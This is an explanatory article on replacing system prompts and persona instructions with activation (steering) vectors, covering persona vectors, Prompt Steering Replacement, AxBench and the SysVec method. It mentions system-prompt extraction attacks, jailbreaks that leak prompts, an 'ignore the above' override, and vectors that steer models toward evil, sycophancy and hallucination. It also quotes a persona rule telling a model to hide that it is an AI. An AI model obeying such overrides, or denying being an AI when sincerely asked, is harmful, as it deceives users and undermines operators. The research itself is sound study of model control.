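# Replacing system prompts and persona instructions with activation vectors

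## What a system prompt does and what an activation vector is

A system prompt is text that the operator of a language model places before a conversation to set the model's role, tone and rules. Users normally do not see it, but the model processes it along with their messages. An activation vector, which many papers call a steering vector, is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while the model computes its answer. Either one can make a model sound cheerful, formal or like a film character. Several research groups have tried to replace the system prompt with a vector that produces the same behaviour. Their experiments mostly use open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters because adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chat services do not usually have.

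Deployed system prompts contain much more than personality. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked prompts from 62 vendors, found that they deal mainly with operational specification rather than values or refusals. The persona instruction, which sets the character or traits the model should show, is the part that research on activation vectors has studied most directly, so it is a natural starting point.

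### The path of a prompt through the model

A typical persona prompt, from the role-playing benchmark RoleLLM, names and describes a character, tells the model to use the character's speaking style, and adds the rule "Do NOT reveal you are an artificial intelligence model or a language model". *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that these prompts are about 337 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with about 26 for the user's question. When the character was Jack Sparrow, the model Qwen3-4B answered in character with the prompt and like a generic explainer of films without it.

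Dong and colleagues also measured how much the prompt affects the quality of answers. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4. Qwen3-4B won 94.5% of these comparisons with the prompt and 38.8% without it, while Llama-3.1-8B won 69.3% with it and 60.4% without. A replacement for the prompt has to recover this difference, which is so small for Llama-3.1-8B that even a weak replacement could score nearly as well as the prompt.

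Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and every layer updates the list. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation; in Llama-3.1-8B it holds 4,096 numbers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update of token i in two steps:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the prompt can affect the answer only through attention. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a probability for every possible next token.

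Attention uses three vectors, all of which the model derives from hidden states with learned matrices. The current token supplies a query. Each token that it may read, itself included, supplies a key and a value. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(query · keyⱼ / √d)

output = Σ aⱼ valueⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where d is the length of the key. As the assistant begins Sparrow's reply, the tokens of the name and of the style rule can receive large weights, and their values then flow into the hidden state from which the model picks its first word. The division in the formula turns the weights into shares of a fixed total, so every token that the conversation adds takes some share away from the others. Position in the context is not all that counts, however. Developers train models to respond differently to system-level and user-level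 instructions, although *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites evidence that this ranking is unreliable in some conflicts.

In these models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the 337 prompt tokens do not depend on what the user types afterwards. A server can compute them once, store them in a key-value cache and reuse them for every user of the same assistant. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) describes this reuse as exact or near-exact. The realistic alternative to a vector is therefore a cached prompt that the server does not recompute, and any claim about efficiency has to start from that comparison. The cached keys and values still take up memory, and each new token still has to attend to them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) points out that the system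 prompt's cache significantly affects latency and throughput because the same prompt is used with every query.

### Adding a vector instead

The simplest alternative leaves the prompt out and changes the hidden state of every token at one chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the activation vector and α is the steering coefficient, which scales v. When v and α stay the same at every token, the method is called constant steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) traces a family of methods back to this formula.

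Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096. Let h = (0.5, 2, 4) be the state just before the first word of a reply, and let v = (3, −1, 0) be a "pirate" direction. Suppose also that no layers follow, that the score of "Aye" is the first number minus the second, and that the score of "Yes" is the second number.

| α | h' | Score of "Aye" | Score of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 2, 4) | −1.5 | 2 |
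| 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 4) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (3.5, 1, 4) | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | (15.5, −3, 4) | 18.5 | −3 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the vector narrows the gap, but "Yes" still scores higher. At 1, the pirate word "Aye" scores higher. At 5, the shift outweighs whatever the state held before, so "Aye" would score highest after almost any question. This is a simplified version of the incoherence that heavy steering produces in real models.

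In a real model, the layers above the chosen one compute their keys and values from the shifted states, so the change reaches a later token both through attention to earlier tokens and through the shift added to its own state.

A system prompt supplies far more information than an activation vector. At a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a 337-token prompt provides 337 hidden states, or about 1.4 million numbers, and each new token draws on them according to its own query. The vector has 4,096 numbers and shifts the hidden state in the same way at every token. It might still capture a pirate's manner of speech, because that style affects nearly every sentence. It seems less suited to the rule about not admitting to being an AI, which matters only when somebody asks. Some methods therefore let the coefficient vary from token to token.

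### Where the vector comes from

Researchers usually obtain v by subtraction. They run the model on answers that show a trait and on matched answers that do not, average each group's hidden states at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first. If the pirate answers averaged (4, 1, 1) and the plain answers (1, 2, 1), the difference would be (3, −1, 0), the vector in the example. The third number cancels because it is the same in both groups, perhaps because both are in English. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still treats this as the standard method.

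Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, trace activation steering to image generators of the 2010s, in which moving along one line in the model's internal space could change the expression on a face. For language models, Activation Addition (2023) subtracted the hidden states of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) averaged over many examples to get a more robust vector. All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may hold only approximately or locally, but argue that this is enough for steering.

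Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and several other institutions, automated the method for personality traits and called the results persona vectors. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary of their work, the procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then writes pairs of opposed system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", along with 40 neutral questions that could elicit the trait. The target model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, writes ten answers to each question under each prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the answers that show the trait and those that do not. Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly an answer expressed each trait.

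The wording of the paired prompts determines what the subtraction isolates. For a humorous persona, *Steering at the Source* (2026) pairs an instruction to use "jokes, puns, and playful language" with one to stay straightforward and serious. The resulting vector points from seriousness to humour. It doesn't include anything else a comedian's prompt might contain, such as a name or a list of forbidden subjects.

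*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) repeats the procedure for altruism on Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and Zhang combined 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes, which gave 500 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100. To exclude answers in which the model had ignored its instructions, they kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one less than 50. They fed the remaining answers back through the model, averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each answer, and took the difference between the altruistic and selfish averages. This gave one vector per layer, and they chose layer 20 of 28 because its effects were stable and easy to interpret.

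Each of these choices can vary. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector: one from the average over the prompt's tokens, one from the average over the answer's tokens, and one from the last prompt token alone. Its experiments used the answer average at a layer about halfway up the model. No formula gives the best layer or coefficient, so researchers find them by trial or borrow them from earlier work.

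The altruism vector changed the model's decisions. In a game where one player receives $100 and chooses how much to give away, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker and less regular effects. Beyond 3 in either direction, the answers lost coherence faster and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A more serious problem for replacing prompts is that the model's words could change without a matching change in its decisions. In a game about making amends, the judge's altruism ratings tripled between coefficients 0 and 5, while the sums offered grew by only half. In a trust game, a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money. A judge that rates only tone can therefore overstate a vector's fidelity, meaning how closely behaviour under the vector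 matches behaviour under the written prompt.

Persona vectors were a tool for monitoring and adjusting single traits. The pipeline that builds them uses written instructions to produce sample answers, so the instructions are still needed to make a vector, though not in the deployed system. Covering everything in the Sparrow prompt would take either several persona vectors at once or a system vector, which researchers train to reproduce the effect of an entire system prompt.

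### Neighbouring methods

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, trains a small correction ΔW to a weight matrix. Because the correction multiplies the layer's input z, the added term ΔWz varies from token to token, while a constant activation vector is the same for every token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) draws this contrast for image models, and the algebra is the same for text. Soft prompts are trained vectors placed in the input like extra words. Gist tokens and similar methods compress a prompt into a few special tokens. Dong and colleagues use only one, with which Qwen3-4B wins 92.9% of the RoleLLM comparisons. Soft prompts and compressed tokens occupy positions in the context, where later tokens attend to them, whereas an activation vector occupies none. A patch vector is an intermediate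 case because it overwrites a hidden state but needs one placeholder token in the context.

### What the replacement is supposed to gain

Supporters of replacing prompts with activation vectors make several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The most obvious claim is that the replacement shortens the context and so reduces computation. Dong and colleagues object that long prompts slow down processing and use up a limited window. How much this matters depends on the length of the conversation. A 337-token prompt makes up 93% of the input when the first question arrives, but only about 2% of a 16,000-token conversation. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) calculates that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds negligible memory and computation in contexts of many thousands of tokens, and criticizes papers for claiming without checking that steering takes little computation.

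Secrecy is a stronger motive for replacing a system prompt with a vector. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025), which introduced the system vector, reports an attack that extracted system prompts from various applications, including ones built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts can also leak as a by-product of other attacks. In an example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Gemma-3-27B repeated its system prompt while answering a long jailbreak. With a vector, the instruction's text is absent from the context, so the model cannot recite it, though a patient user might still work out the instruction from the model's behavior.

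Activation vectors may also make it harder for a user to override the operator's instructions. A written rule and a user's "ignore the above" are both text in the same context, and the model may follow the user instead. Stanford NLP says that vectors trained with Reference-free Preference Steering resist jailbreaks that defeat prompting on Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models. But the software adds the vector to hidden states that the user's words still affect, so removing the written rule does not by itself guarantee resistance.

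The last claim is that a system prompt's influence fades over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues (2024) that models drift from their instructions within as few as eight rounds, perhaps because the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, that result came from LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, in conversation with itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, almost at once in a few cases, while one barely drifted. That drift was away from the default assistant's manner, which is not quite the same as losing a persona assigned by a prompt. A constant activation vector would not shrink as the conversation grows, but the hidden states it is added to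 keep changing, so only long experiments can settle whether it keeps behaviour steady over hundreds of turns.

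## How a written prompt changes hidden states, and how well a vector can imitate it

A vector can replace a written instruction only if the instruction's effect inside the model is simple enough for a vector to reproduce. Heyman and Vandeputte (Nokia Bell Labs, ICML 2026) measured that effect directly, built a replacement that imitates it, and compared the replacement with the written instruction on seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

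### The prompt's effect as a difference

The measurement takes two passes through the model. In the first pass, the model answers a question under an instruction, such as an instruction to flatter the user. In the second, the software feeds the same answer back through the model after the bare question, without the instruction. The answer's tokens are identical in both passes, so any difference between their hidden states comes from the instruction. For token i of the answer, at a given layer, the prompt's effect is

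Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the state without the instruction gives back the state with it, exactly. In this sense prompt steering is already a kind of activation steering, except that the model works out a new vector for every token from all the text before it. It reduces to constant steering, with the same αv at every token, under two assumptions:

- Single direction: every difference lies along one vector, so Δᵢ = cᵢv, where cᵢ is a number.
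- Equal strength: all the differences have the same length, so ‖Δᵢ‖ = ‖Δⱼ‖ for any two tokens i and j.

Heyman and Vandeputte consider it plausible that a prompt shifts hidden states in a single direction, because earlier steering research has found many directions that change behaviour. However, the strength of the shift varies between tokens. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted some tokens strongly and barely moved others, and other traits and models behaved similarly. The large shifts fell on the punctuation between sentences and on points where the answer could turn towards the trait or away from it. In one example, a user complains that holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it "wholeheartedly" shares the sentiment. The model could still have disagreed just before that word, but once it has written "whole", the rest of the word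 presumably follows with or without the instruction.

The prompt's effect also varies across layers. Layers that add a lot from the prompt alternate with layers that add almost nothing from it after the first few tokens of the question. When Heyman and Vandeputte isolated each layer's contribution, the last layer with a large contribution, or the one after it, matched the layer that *Persona Vectors* uses for steering in eight of nine combinations of model and trait. The prompt would have made most of its contribution by that layer, which may be why a vector steers best there.

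The attention formula helps explain why the strength varies. Suppose the current token gives an ordinary context token a weight of 1 and an instruction token a weight of 3, and their values are 2 and 6. Together they add 1·2 + 3·6 = 20 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator. One token with a weight of 4 and a value of 5 would add the same amounts, so software could delete the instruction token and shift the ordinary one to that weight and value. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a shift always exists for a single attention head, provided that some change to the ordinary token's state changes its match with the query but not its value.

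The merged token can be wrong for the next token, which has a different query. If that query weights the two original tokens equally, at 1 each, the merged token would need a weight of 2 and a value of 4, but its value is still 5. Zhu and Zhu show that one fixed shift stays exact for a whole family of queries, and that outside this family the error is at most proportional to the distance from it. Each further prompt token can shrink the family. In their measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow as they lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens. The proof holds the surrounding hidden states fixed, so it does not show that a vector is equivalent to a prompt when a model writes freely, but it does suggest that long prompts are harder to imitate. A head of Llama-3.1-8B has keys of 128 numbers, so the 337 tokens of a typical role-playing prompt could in principle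 shrink the family to a single query.

### A vector with its own volume control

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction and drop equal strength. They assume instead that a token's own hidden state, before any steering, contains enough information to predict how strongly the prompt would have acted on it. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a coefficient for each token and multiplies the vector by it:

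λ(h) = ReLU(h·w + b)

h' = h + α λ(h) v

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The vector w and the number b determine which tokens need steering, v is the direction, and α still scales the steering across the whole answer. The "pirate" vector from the earlier example was v = (3, −1, 0). With w = (0, 1, 0), b = −1 and α = 1, a token in state (0.5, 2, 4) gets λ = 1 and moves to (3.5, 1, 4), which was enough to make "Aye" the most likely next token. A token in state (0.5, 0.4, 4) gives −0.6 before the ReLU and 0 after it, so its state doesn't change.

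The design works like a small version of attention, with w in place of an instruction token's key and v in place of its value. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the method needs only 8,193 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a plain vector. Heyman and Vandeputte built a single-layer version and an all-layer version, which has a separate detector and vector at every layer. Steering at one layer can fully reproduce the prompt's effect only if the prompt has no further effect in later layers.

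The replacement was trained in two ways. Training on activation error minimises the squared difference between the hidden states produced by the written prompt and those produced by the replacement. The single-layer version counts this error at its own layer and every later one, which discourages shifts that match well at that layer but cause errors in later ones. Training on likelihood doesn't compare hidden states, and instead maximises the probability that the steered model gives to the answer the prompted model wrote. Both methods add a penalty to keep the detector from settling at zero for every token.

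Heyman and Vandeputte take the training answers from the prompted model itself and discard those in which the prompt failed. For personality traits, they keep an answer only if language-model judges give it at least half marks both for showing the trait and for coherence. The replacement therefore imitates only the prompt's successful answers, which is how it can beat the prompt on average. This also makes the comparison slightly different from a strict test of fidelity, since a perfect copy would reproduce the prompt's failures too. During training, α equals the judge's trait score, so the detector has to find only where to steer, and the operator can set the overall strength later.

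### Results for personality traits

The personality experiments used the persona-vector pipeline, with its opposing instructions and judge, to test three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The settings were tuned beforehand on two other traits, apathy and humor. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 20 new questions per trait.

Stronger steering makes answers less coherent, so a trait score alone is of little use. Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the α at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, and compared trait scores at that value. All the trained methods in this table used activation error. Scores run from 0 to 100.

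| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant, one layer, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The standard method, a difference of means at one layer, scores a third to a half as high as the prompt. The all-layer PSR model scores slightly higher than the prompt on both Llama models and 12 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt was weakest on Qwen, so filtering out the prompt's failures probably helped most there.

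Much of the improvement comes from steering at every layer rather than from the coefficient that varies by token. At a single layer, the varying coefficient adds 9 to 25 points to a trained constant vector. Constant steering at all layers instead of one adds 35 to 41 points. With steering at every layer, the varying coefficient gains 5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, makes no real difference on Qwen and loses 3 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Constant steering at all layers comes close to the full method and beats the prompt on two of the three models, although Heyman and Vandeputte found it more prone to oversteering when α is too high. Both all-layer methods use a separate vector for each layer, so on Qwen they use 28 vectors rather than one.

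The choice of coherence level matters almost as much as the method. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at a fixed coherence of 80, the difference-of-means score on Qwen rose from 34.8 to 74.8. Anyone who accepts slightly muddled answers would conclude that this simple vector works well. The coherence scores are also flawed, because the judge's instructions reserve full marks for answers with "no hallucinations", and hallucinating is one of the three traits. This affects prompts and vectors alike, but it makes it less clear what "equally coherent" means for that trait.

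### Does the replacement copy the prompt or only its results?

A vector might produce flattering answers by a route quite unlike the prompt's. To check this, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the shifts in hidden states directly, using a relative error:

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(vector)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and an error of 1 is the result without steering. For reference, the prompt was also compared with other prompts that asked for the same trait in different words.

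From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer PSR model for sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B had hidden states clearly closer to those under the original prompt than paraphrases of that prompt did. Other traits and models showed similar trends. This is the best evidence that a small add-on can reproduce what a persona instruction does internally, but the comparison used answers the prompted model had already written. It therefore does not show how far the steered and prompted models would diverge when the steered model writes its own answer.

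The same measurements suggest that constant steering can work, despite applying the same strength at every token, because later layers may redistribute its effect to the tokens where it matters. At the layer where a single-layer method acts, its error rises above 1, meaning the states there are further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering. In later layers the error falls below 1, and by layer 26 a constant vector trained at layer 16 produces something like the prompt's uneven pattern across tokens.

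Different vectors can produce similar hidden states. The all-layer versions of PSR and constant steering learned very different directions, even at layers where both closely matched the prompted states. Heyman and Vandeputte warn against assuming that one of these vectors shows what the prompt does at its layer, because the vectors are trained jointly and each is adapted to all the later ones.

### Format instructions

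Instructions about format are a harder test, and a script can check most of them without a judge. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types from Stolfo and colleagues' extended version of the IFEval benchmark, including writing without commas, answering in JSON (a structured data format), using only lower case and producing a given number of sections. The figures below give the percentage of answers that obeyed, with α fixed at 1 and training on likelihood.

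| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant vector at one layer has almost no effect on three of the four models, but letting its strength vary by token raises compliance above 50% on all four. Varying the strength helps with instructions such as a ban on commas, which matters only where a comma might come next. Still, the all-layer PSR model falls 14 points short of the prompt on Gemma-2-9B, the model that follows written instructions best, and only roughly matches the prompt on the other three.

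Training on activation error had worked better than training on likelihood for personality, but it did worse for instructions. The all-layer model trained this way scored 48.8 instead of 69.0 on Phi-3-mini, and 54.1 instead of 61.1 on Mistral. For several instruction types, the activation error hardly fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that a single direction cannot capture the prompt's effect for these instructions. Training on likelihood can still produce the right output by finding a different shift, even when the vector fails to imitate the prompt's hidden states.

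Five of the 12 types need an argument, such as how many sections to write or which phrase to end on. The experiment trains only one replacement per type, so the replacement for "use several sections" can't specify three sections. Without these five types, the all-layer PSR model beats the prompt on three of the four models, scoring 78.8 against 67.6 on Phi-3-mini, 77.6 against 67.8 on Gemma-2-2B and 68.7 against 63.4 on Mistral. On Gemma-2-9B it still trails the prompt, 78.1 to 85.4, and its coherence is 82.6 compared with the prompt's 93.9. On that model, the version trained on activation error instead of likelihood follows instructions about as often (78.7) with a coherence of 94.7, so likelihood training is not always the better choice for formats.

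The failure with arguments may matter less in practice than on the benchmark, which requires a single replacement that works for every number. An operator who wants every answer in exactly three sections knows the number in advance and could train a replacement for that one rule.

Zhu and Zhu offer independent evidence on two formats that take no arguments, using plain difference-of-means directions on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion. The models solved mathematics problems and had to give the final answer either in a typeset box or in plain text. Prompting worked well for boxes, while steering gave stronger control over plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers by default, which a written request for plain text must overcome. They also found that steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting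 there, often kept much of the effect, even though the final answer appears long after the steering has stopped. Their experiments don't show whether the early shift persists in the model's states or simply changes the first words, which then guide the rest.

Operators who care more about compliance than about saving context or hiding the instruction can combine the written instruction with activation vectors. When Heyman and Vandeputte kept the written instruction and added the single-layer PSR model, compliance across all 12 types rose to 89.8 on Phi-3-mini, 83.2 on Gemma-2-2B, 85.5 on Mistral and 93.1 on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral and by less on the other models.

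### AxBench and its 500 concepts

Three traits and a dozen formats are a narrow sample. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, provided a much wider one. Their benchmark takes 500 concepts for each task from the labels of sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into a large number of directions that people can try to interpret. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model has to answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer. A language-model judge then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the benchmark combines them as a harmonic mean:

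score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer with the concept half present gets 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so steering can't score well by producing incoherent text about the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the test requests and scored it on the other half. In their tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting beat every steering method then available.

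PSR reverses that order. The table gives scores out of 2 for the concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| PSR, one layer, likelihood | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| PSR, one layer, activation error | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant, all layers, activation error | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers, activation error | 0.871 | 1.120 |
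| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Constant steering at all layers again comes close. With steering at a single layer, the better training method depends on the model, so an operator will probably need to try both. For comparison, a single vector trained with Reference-free Preference Steering scored 0.606 and 0.892.

The all-layer PSR model expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does, but it answers the user's question less well. On Gemma-2-2B, its concept score is 1.064 against the prompt's 0.719, while its relevance score is 1.427 against 1.760. The differences are smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where the concept scores are 1.202 and 1.055 and the relevance scores are 1.743 and 1.858. An assistant's operator might not consider this an improvement, even with a higher harmonic mean. The vector was also trained on AxBench's example answers, which were written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger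 model, so part of its gain over the prompt may come from better examples rather than better imitation.

Later work has questioned AxBench's scoring. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports AxBench results as the best average over steering strengths, with no minimum for quality, and then tests the effect of adding one. When the minimum for fluency and relevance rises above 1.2 out of 2, scores drop most for the methods that steer most strongly, and at 1.7 there is no concept on which every method qualifies. The paper also found that unsteered models score about 0.16 on 50 of the concepts. If that holds for Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means, which scored 0.178, is hardly better than no steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders, searched 20 strengths separately for each direction it tested, while the written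 prompt had no strength to tune. This search is legitimate, since an operator could do it too, but it means that steering scores often reflect many attempts, while prompting scores reflect only one.

### Which instructions fit along one direction

The results so far suggest that traits survive conversion to a vector better than detailed rules do. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, looked for the reason in the geometry of the hidden states. They studied 20 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which is far larger than any model Heyman and Vandeputte tested. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposed instructions with 100 questions and computed a difference vector for each of the 500 combinations. These vectors would all point the same way if the concept were a single direction.

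They don't. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the wording of the instruction for only 16%; the rest came from particular combinations of question and wording. Robertson and colleagues summarise this with a ratio that they call granularity:

granularity = average similarity within the same question / average similarity over all pairs

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors. A ratio well above 1 means that different wordings give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question. The single vector is then a compromise that fits none of the questions very well. On Gemma 3 27B, the ratio was highest for referring to books and articles (1.18), inserting numbers (1.15) and describing charts (1.11), and lowest for hallucinating (0.73). That ordering seems reasonable, because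 the right book or number depends on the user's question. Sycophancy (0.97) and evil (1.02) fell in between, so Heyman and Vandeputte's personality results come from traits that range from average to easy to imitate with a single vector.

Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best steering scores, with a correlation of −0.46. Steering matched or beat a written prompt on low-granularity concepts, but stayed below it on high-granularity ones even after a long search. The correlation is moderate, and Robertson and colleagues argue that poor results often come from a bad choice of layer or coefficient rather than the lack of a usable direction. Starting with the layers where the 500 vectors agree most cut the average number of trials needed to get close to the best setting from 13.7 to 8.2. AxBench steers all its concepts at the same few layers, so it may understate what a single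 vector can do at a well-chosen layer.

The experiments support replacing an instruction with one direction when the instruction asks for a manner or theme that stays much the same across questions. One direction can also replace an instruction for a fixed format that takes no argument, but the evidence favours a coefficient that varies by token, and the written prompt still did better on the strongest model in the format tests. One direction is a poor substitute for instructions whose content depends on the question or that specify a number or phrase. Most deployed system prompts combine several of these kinds of instruction with facts and procedures that none of these benchmarks covers. In their lay summary for ICML, Heyman and Vandeputte say the method is aimed at single instructions, not full system prompts, and is "not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting".

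## Training one vector to stand in for a whole system prompt

SysVec compresses a whole system prompt into one vector at one layer. Bochuan Cao and colleagues presented the method in *You Can't Steal Nothing* at the security conference CCS 2025. In their tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this system vector scored almost exactly as well as the written prompt. That is surprising because it is a form of constant steering at a single layer, which fell well short of the prompt in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests.

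### Training on pairs of answers

The training data need no human labels. GPT-4o writes questions that users of the assistant might ask, and the target model answers each one twice, once with the system prompt and once without. The answer written with the system prompt is always labeled preferred and the other rejected, without any check of which is better. For example, when asked what a campaign setting is in Dungeons & Dragons, Llama-3-8B began "Ah, a most excellent question, my dear adventurer!" with a dungeon master's prompt, but listed geography, climate and culture without it.

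The software then starts from a random vector v and adds it to the hidden states at the chosen layer, with only the question in the context. It measures how much v changes the probability of each stored answer. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the calculation uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Cao and colleagues adapted their loss from Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to fine-tune models on people's preferences. For a question x, it comes to

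gain(y) = log P(y | x, with v) − log P(y | x, without v)

loss = −log σ( β · [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)] )

- gain(preferred) is the amount by which the vector raises the log-probability of the answer written under the prompt.
- gain(rejected) is the same amount for the plain answer. The minus sign rewards a vector that makes this answer less likely.
- β is a positive constant that sets how fast the loss falls as the gap between the two gains widens.
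- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the scaled gap into a number between 0 and 1. Its negative logarithm is close to zero when that number is close to 1.

Training averages this loss over all the questions and follows its gradient back through the upper layers to v. The model's own weights stay frozen, so the only things that change are the 4,096 numbers in the vector. Some invented figures, with β = 0.1, show how the loss behaves:

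| Vector | Gain, preferred answer | Gain, rejected answer | Scaled gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Promotes the prompted answer | +20 | −10 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Mostly suppresses the plain answer | −5 | −35 | 3 | 0.05 |

The last two vectors have the same loss, even though the third makes the prompted answer less likely than it is with no vector. A low loss therefore shows that the vector separates the two answers, but the model may still not write the prompted one.

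The loss also gives progressively less weight to pairs that the vector already separates. It multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−scaled gap), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the scaled gap reaches 3. If a theatrical greeting is enough to distinguish the dungeon master's answer from a plain list, the pair soon has little further effect on the vector, whether or not the vector has captured the finer rules. Training on likelihood alone, which Heyman and Vandeputte used in some of their experiments, continues to use every token of the prompted answer, but much of that answer consists of ordinary facts about the game that the model would have produced anyway. Cao and colleagues argue that contrasting the two answers directs the training towards what the prompt changes and so reduces overfitting.

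For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, Cao and colleagues added the vector at layer 15 of 32 with a coefficient of 1, and trained for 25 passes through the data. For Mistral-7B, they used layer 13, a coefficient of 2.5 and 5 passes. Each pass covered 800 questions in batches of 8, so they updated the vector 2,500 times for each Llama model and 500 times for Mistral.

### Five leaked prompts

Cao and colleagues picked five prompts at random from a public collection of leaked GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. *You Can't Steal Nothing* prints all five in full, so readers can see what the vectors had to reproduce.

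| Prompt | Tokens | Role | One of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 261 | Companion from the video game Genshin Impact | Use emojis |
| Advisor | 286 | Assistant for academic writing | Offer at least three alternatives when rewriting |
| D&D | 403 | Dungeon master | Ask about one aspect of a character at a time |
| ML | 465 | Playful teacher of statistics and machine learning | Ask whether the user wants a hint before giving one |
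| Stoic | 996 | Marcus Aurelius, Epictetus or Seneca | Ask exactly one question in each reply |

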